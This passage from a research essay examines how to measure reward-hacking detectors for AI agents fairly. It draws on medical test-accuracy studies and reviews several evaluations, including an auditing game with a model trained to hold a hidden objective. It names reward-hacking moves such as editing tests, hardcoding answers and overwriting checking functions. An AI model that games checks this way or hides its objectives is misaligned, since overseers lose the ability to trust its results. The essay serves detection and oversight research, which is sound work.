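Medical studies often break these rules. *Improving the Quality of Diagnostic Studies Evaluating Point of Care Tests* says that whoever reads a test must always be blinded to the reference result, and it found that a lack of blinding was among the most frequent problems in 17 studies of one rapid HIV test. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* reviewed 57 case-control and 18 cross-sectional studies of blood tests for Lyme disease. Only three reported blinding the people who assessed the test. Researchers often chose the cut-off for a positive result after the study was over,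 and many included the blood test in the reference standard.

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Lijmer and colleagues (1999), who compared 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. For a detector that flags 80% of hacks and 10% of clean runs, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the ratio is 36. Studies that recruited patients and healthy controls separately had ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients in such studies tend to be the "sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", so the studies leave out the difficult cases in between.

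Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, all but one of which had at least one design flaw. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the detector above, keeping its false positive rate at 10%.

| Flaw in the study | Estimated by | Odds ratio multiplied by (95% interval) | A recall of 80% would appear as |
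|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever made the diagnosis knew the test result | Lijmer and colleagues | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 84% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 86% |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results | Lijmer and colleagues | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 90% |
| Patients and controls recruited separately | Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 92% |
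| Severe cases compared with healthy controls | Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 95% |

If detectors behave like medical tests, which nobody has checked, then drawing hacks and clean runs from different sources biases measured accuracy more than letting the labeller see the detector's verdict. The later estimate for separate groups is higher than the earlier one, but its interval is too wide to confirm or contradict a threefold effect. Rutjes and colleagues also warn that the size of the effect may vary between situations. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, for example, removing four studies with overt control groups made no material difference to the pooled accuracy. However, only five studies remained, and the interval for their odds ratio ran from 69 to 1,130, so a threefold bias could easily have gone unnoticed.

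The medical evidence is thinnest for the leaks most specific to hand-written features. *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), a systematic review, found no evidence on how much it matters if the test forms part of the diagnosis, or if researchers choose the threshold arbitrarily. These are the closest medical equivalents of a feature that repeats the labelling rule and a feature adjusted to fit the test cases. The rules against these practices rest on argument in both medicine and detector research.

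Following the rules can also be impractical. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. So few children have a hearing impairment that the researchers felt compelled to recruit cases and controls separately, although they knew this introduces bias. Collecting 50 natural hacks from an agent that hacks in 1% of its runs poses the same problem, because it requires reviewing about 5,000 runs.

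### Limiting what repeated tests reveal

Blinding is hard to maintain when an author wants to improve a detector, because every test score reveals something about the test cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to answer an author's questions about a test set while revealing very little about it. The author may read the training cases freely but has no access to the holdout cases, which only a program can read. For each feature the author proposes, the program does the following:

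1. It computes the feature's accuracy on the training cases and on the holdout cases.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it reports the training accuracy. The author learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout accuracy with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

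The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the author can't work out the exact holdout accuracy by submitting slightly different features. Suppose the threshold is four percentage points. If a feature is right on 70% of the training cases and 68% of the holdout cases, the program returns 70%, which the author already knew. If it is right on only 52% of the holdout cases, the program returns a number near 52%, and the author learns that the training accuracy was a fluke.

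The method works because swapping any single holdout case for another would hardly change the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, was developed to protect individuals in databases. Because the answers barely depend on particular cases, features chosen using them can't fit the quirks of those cases very closely. Only questions about features that overfit the training data use up the budget, so an author can ask a very large number of others.

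Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with random labels and 10,000 variables unrelated to them. An analyst who kept the variables that looked useful in both the training data and an ordinary holdout built a classifier that appeared to be about 63% accurate on the holdout. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set step, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a step of five points, a contestant who starts at 50% can see at most ten improvements, however many entries they submit, so they learn almost nothing from most entries. This defeats an attack that Blum and Hardt describe, in which someone submits random guesses, keeps the ones that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority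 vote. The author in the earlier example unintentionally did much the same thing by keeping five lucky features out of 200.

Both methods address selection error and need a fairly large test set. With 40 holdout cases, a useless feature's accuracy will differ from 50% by more than four points about 64% of the time by chance, so a four-point threshold would soon exhaust the budget. The author also can't read the hacks that the detector missed, which is how most people improve a text pattern.

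Neither method helps if the test cases are biased. Both methods keep the reported score close to the score the detector would get on more cases of the same kind. In the invented example, where the author wrote test cases to match the feature, a reusable holdout built from those cases would still give a score of about 95%, however strictly its answers were limited.

### Freezing the rules

An easier way to stop test cases from influencing features is to finish the features first. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) partly did this with 170 rules that intercept dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting system files or sending out passwords. The rules are not meant for reward hacking, but they are the same kind of detector, made of text patterns that a person wrote and tested on labelled examples.

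Yang also used the 300 scenarios in the first test set to develop the rules. Some scenarios use made-up web addresses such as `evil.com`, and four rules match those addresses. Real attackers don't use such addresses, so Yang moved the four rules to a separate file that the normal software never loads, and wrote automatic tests to check this. Accuracy was 97.0% with the four rules and 95.0% without them. The difference of about six scenarios directly measures one leak, and Yang uses the lower figure as the headline result.

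It is a lower bound on the total leak, because the other 170 rules were developed alongside the same scenarios. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3% on the current set, and a version with 86 rules scored 97.7%. Much of that improvement must be real, but a set that guided development can't be used to measure how much.

The second set, with 630 scenarios, was meant to settle this. Yang wrote it after freezing version 0.4.0 of the rules and calls it independent. However, Yang is the paper's only author and credits no one else with writing the scenarios, so "independent" seems to mean only that they were written after the rules and cover other software tools. Yang then added rules for scenarios that the detector had missed, kept those scenarios in the set, and scored the patched version. Yang acknowledges that the result is not a test on unseen cases.

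The score is 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its approximate accuracies for safe, moderately risky and dangerous scenarios imply an overall score of about 95.3%, which supports the lower figure. In the table with the higher figure, the first two batches of scenarios score 100% and the other three average 95.8%. More patching of the early batches could explain this gap, though those batches may also have been easier.

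The paper doesn't report the score of the frozen rules before any patches, which would have been the most useful figure. Running version 0.4.0 on the 630 scenarios, which are public, might still recover it. But the paper counts 170 rules in both version 0.4.0 and the tested version, so someone would first have to find out when the added rules went in. Freezing the rules takes almost no effort, but it loses most of its value if the author doesn't record the first score before fixing anything.

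### Dated records

An outsider can check a freeze only if there is a reliable record of what was written when. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) used their project's version history to establish the timing. They were testing language-model agents at the chipmaker Infineon that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. Late in development, they discovered that the prompt had been giving the agent the correct answer and the margin of error allowed.

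Ye and Lin fixed the prompt on 18 May 2026 and reran everything. They point out that new runs don't undo any decision based on the leaky ones, such as choosing a passing threshold because those runs met it. The version history showed that the questions, the text an answer had to contain and the required confidence levels dated from before the fix. Ye and Lin first wrote the rules for detecting suspicious runs after it, on 22 May.

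The leak reached the agent, not the detector, so the dates remove one particular suspicion about the detector's rules, but they don't show what else Ye and Lin knew. The rules target a failure that a person had found by reading a log, in which a model gave the right value without opening the datasheet. One rule flags a run that never navigated the document, and the other flags a run that never used the search or table tools. To test the rules, Ye and Lin produced 50 faulty runs by removing exactly those tools. The detector caught all 50, a result they describe as true by construction.

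They also tried faults that the rules were not designed for. In 100 runs, the agents could use every tool, but the tools returned either nothing or the contents of the wrong datasheet. Eight runs ended with an answer, and all eight answers were wrong. Neither rule can catch these runs, because the agent did call the tools. A test author who didn't know the rules might well have thought of a wrong document before a missing search tool.

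Ye and Lin are similarly careful in estimating their false positive rate. The detector flagged none of 207 clean runs, which would put the rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. But the runs repeat the same 25 questions, and counting each question as one independent result raises the limit to about 11%.

### Having someone else do it again

Ye and Lin used blinding to repair the parts that predated the fix. A second person worked out the required answers from the datasheets without seeing the original list or any of the agents' runs. The two lists agreed on 21 of 25 questions, after allowing for differences in notation. Of the other four, the second person had written one answer in different units and copied the wrong number for another, and the remaining two had no answer. One of these was an oversight, but the other exposed a defect in the question, which specified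 a supply voltage of 3.0 V although the datasheet gives the value at 1.8 V.

This is decent evidence that the leak hadn't distorted the answers, and it took one person and 25 questions. The exercise also shows how easily blinding fails. The first draft of the instructions gave away four answers. Ye and Lin caught those but missed a fifth, which they had used as a formatting example. They lost the other half of the exercise, on confidence levels, because the second person misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. A trial run on two or three questions might have caught this.

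Whoever writes a test case can also be kept from knowing its label. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether agents base their answers on evidence they were allowed to use. A language model writes the questions from the people, dates and type of event involved, but never receives the correct answer. A program then rejects any question that contains the answer, the name of a relevant document or wording that hints at the answer. If the model keeps failing this check, the program uses a fixed template instead.

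A model that rewrites trajectories, as in *Terminal Wrench*, should likewise work without being told which ones are hacks. This takes little extra effort beyond having the model process the clean runs too, but blinding can't remove existing differences, such as how an agent behaves after someone tells it to cheat.

If complete separation isn't possible, a researcher can at least look for signs of favouritism. Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared three models that had helped build *MOSAIC-Bench*, a security benchmark for coding agents, with six that had not. The average rates were 60.1% for the first group and 69.9% for the second. They claim only that they found no detectable advantage, not that the test rules out circularity. This caution is right, since three models are few and may differ from the other six in many ways. A more sensitive check for a detector would compare its results on cases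 its author wrote with its results on cases other people wrote, and make the same comparison for a second detector that neither group helped build.

### Testers who do not know what was planted

The strictest separation in AI research so far is probably Anthropic's auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors of reward models. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the first group had instilled it. Three found it, using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and tools that read the model's internal activations. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or training data.

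Because the teams didn't know the objective, they could not have built a tool to match it. The study of rubric-based training lacked this safeguard, since one team chose both the planted shortcuts and the tools for finding them. Such a game is hard to run, because someone has to train a model specially for it and each team can play only once before its members know the answer. The game also involved only one model and one objective, so three successes out of four don't establish a detection rate, and the result doesn't show how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

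Whether searching the training data counts as leakage depends on who will use the method. A developer auditing its own model has the data, so the test was fair for that use. An outside auditor usually doesn't have it, so the fourth team's failure may be the more relevant result there.

### A protocol for three people

A small team can combine most of these safeguards without training a special model. Suppose a company wants to detect reward hacking by its own coding agent and can assign three people to the work. One writes the features, one collects and labels the test cases, and one runs the test. The table shows what each person may see.

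| | Feature author | Case author | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cases | From the start | Never | From the start |
| Features and threshold | From the start | After the test | After the freeze |
| Test cases and labels | After the test | From the start | After the freeze |

The three first agree on a definition of reward hacking that describes behaviour and doesn't mention any feature. They might define it as gaining credit by interfering with the measurement, or by using answers the agent was not supposed to have, instead of doing the task. They also decide whether a failed attempt counts, since detectors trained under one definition can do worse than chance under the other.

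The feature author then works with a separate set of development cases, which they may read as closely as they like. They log every feature they try, including those they quickly drop. The tester uses this log to get a realistic value of k, the number of features considered, and to estimate how much of the development score may be due to luck. When the feature author is satisfied, they commit the code, the threshold and any prompts to a repository with a date that nobody can alter.

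Meanwhile, the case author collects perhaps 60 hacks and 150 clean runs. The author should find as many natural hacks as possible, partly by reading random runs that no detector has flagged, and fill the gaps with elicited ones. If the hacks come from 20 exploit families, with three from each and a correlation of 0.5 within a family, they are as informative as 30 independent hacks. A measured recall of 80% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%.

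About half of the clean runs should share the surface signs of hacks. In some, the agent edits a test file because the task requires it, reads the checking script to understand an error, or deletes temporary files that happen to include a test, as Gemini did in *EvilGenie*. Others should come from agents that received the same instruction to look for loopholes but solved the task honestly. Without these runs, a low false positive rate may only mean that the clean runs were easy to tell apart from hacks.

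The case author labels every run from the definition, using system records and the grader's code as well as the trajectory. Labelling is by far the most time-consuming part of the protocol. At 20 minutes a run, 210 runs take 70 hours. A colleague who knows neither the features nor the first labels should label a random 60 of them again, which takes another 20 hours. If the two disagree often, the definition is too vague and needs revising before the tester runs anything.

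The tester first runs four baselines: a classifier that sees only the first few actions, one that sees only the length of the run, a short list of obvious keywords, and an LLM judge with a generic, unadjusted prompt. If the first two do well, the cases contain an artefact, and the case author has to fix it before the detector is scored. The tester then runs the frozen detector once and records the result.

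The generic judge also helps interpret a drop in the detector's performance. Suppose the detector's accuracy falls from 92% on the development cases to 74% on the test cases, while the judge's falls from 85% to 80%. The test cases are evidently somewhat harder in general, which might account for five points of the detector's 18-point drop. The other 13 points are a rough estimate of how much the detector's features were fitted to the development cases. The estimate is rough because the test cases could be harder in ways that affect rules more than language models.

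After the test, the team should read the missed hacks and improve the detector. The patched detector will probably be better, but the published score applies only to the frozen one. The 210 cases are now development cases, so scoring the new version requires new ones. If the team can't collect new cases every time, it can divide the test set into two or three portions and open one for each major version, though the confidence intervals will be wider.

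The report should give the definition, the date of the freeze, the number of features tried, the first score, the baselines and any exceptions to the rules in the table. Small teams will have exceptions. For example, the case author may have overheard a conversation about a feature, and readers can allow for that only if the report mentions it.

These precautions help little if the feature author and the case author learned about reward hacking from the same place. Even if they work separately, they may both still start with edited tests, hardcoded answers and overwritten checking functions, because the same few papers and incident reports describe them. TRACE shares a list with Shihab and colleagues in this way. Asking a language model to invent the cases is unlikely to help, since it was probably trained on the same papers. The team can look for a case author from another field, such as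 a security tester, and report recall separately for hacks that resemble a published exploit and hacks that don't. The second group may contain only five or six cases, and recall on so few cases is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch exploits that neither author has imagined.
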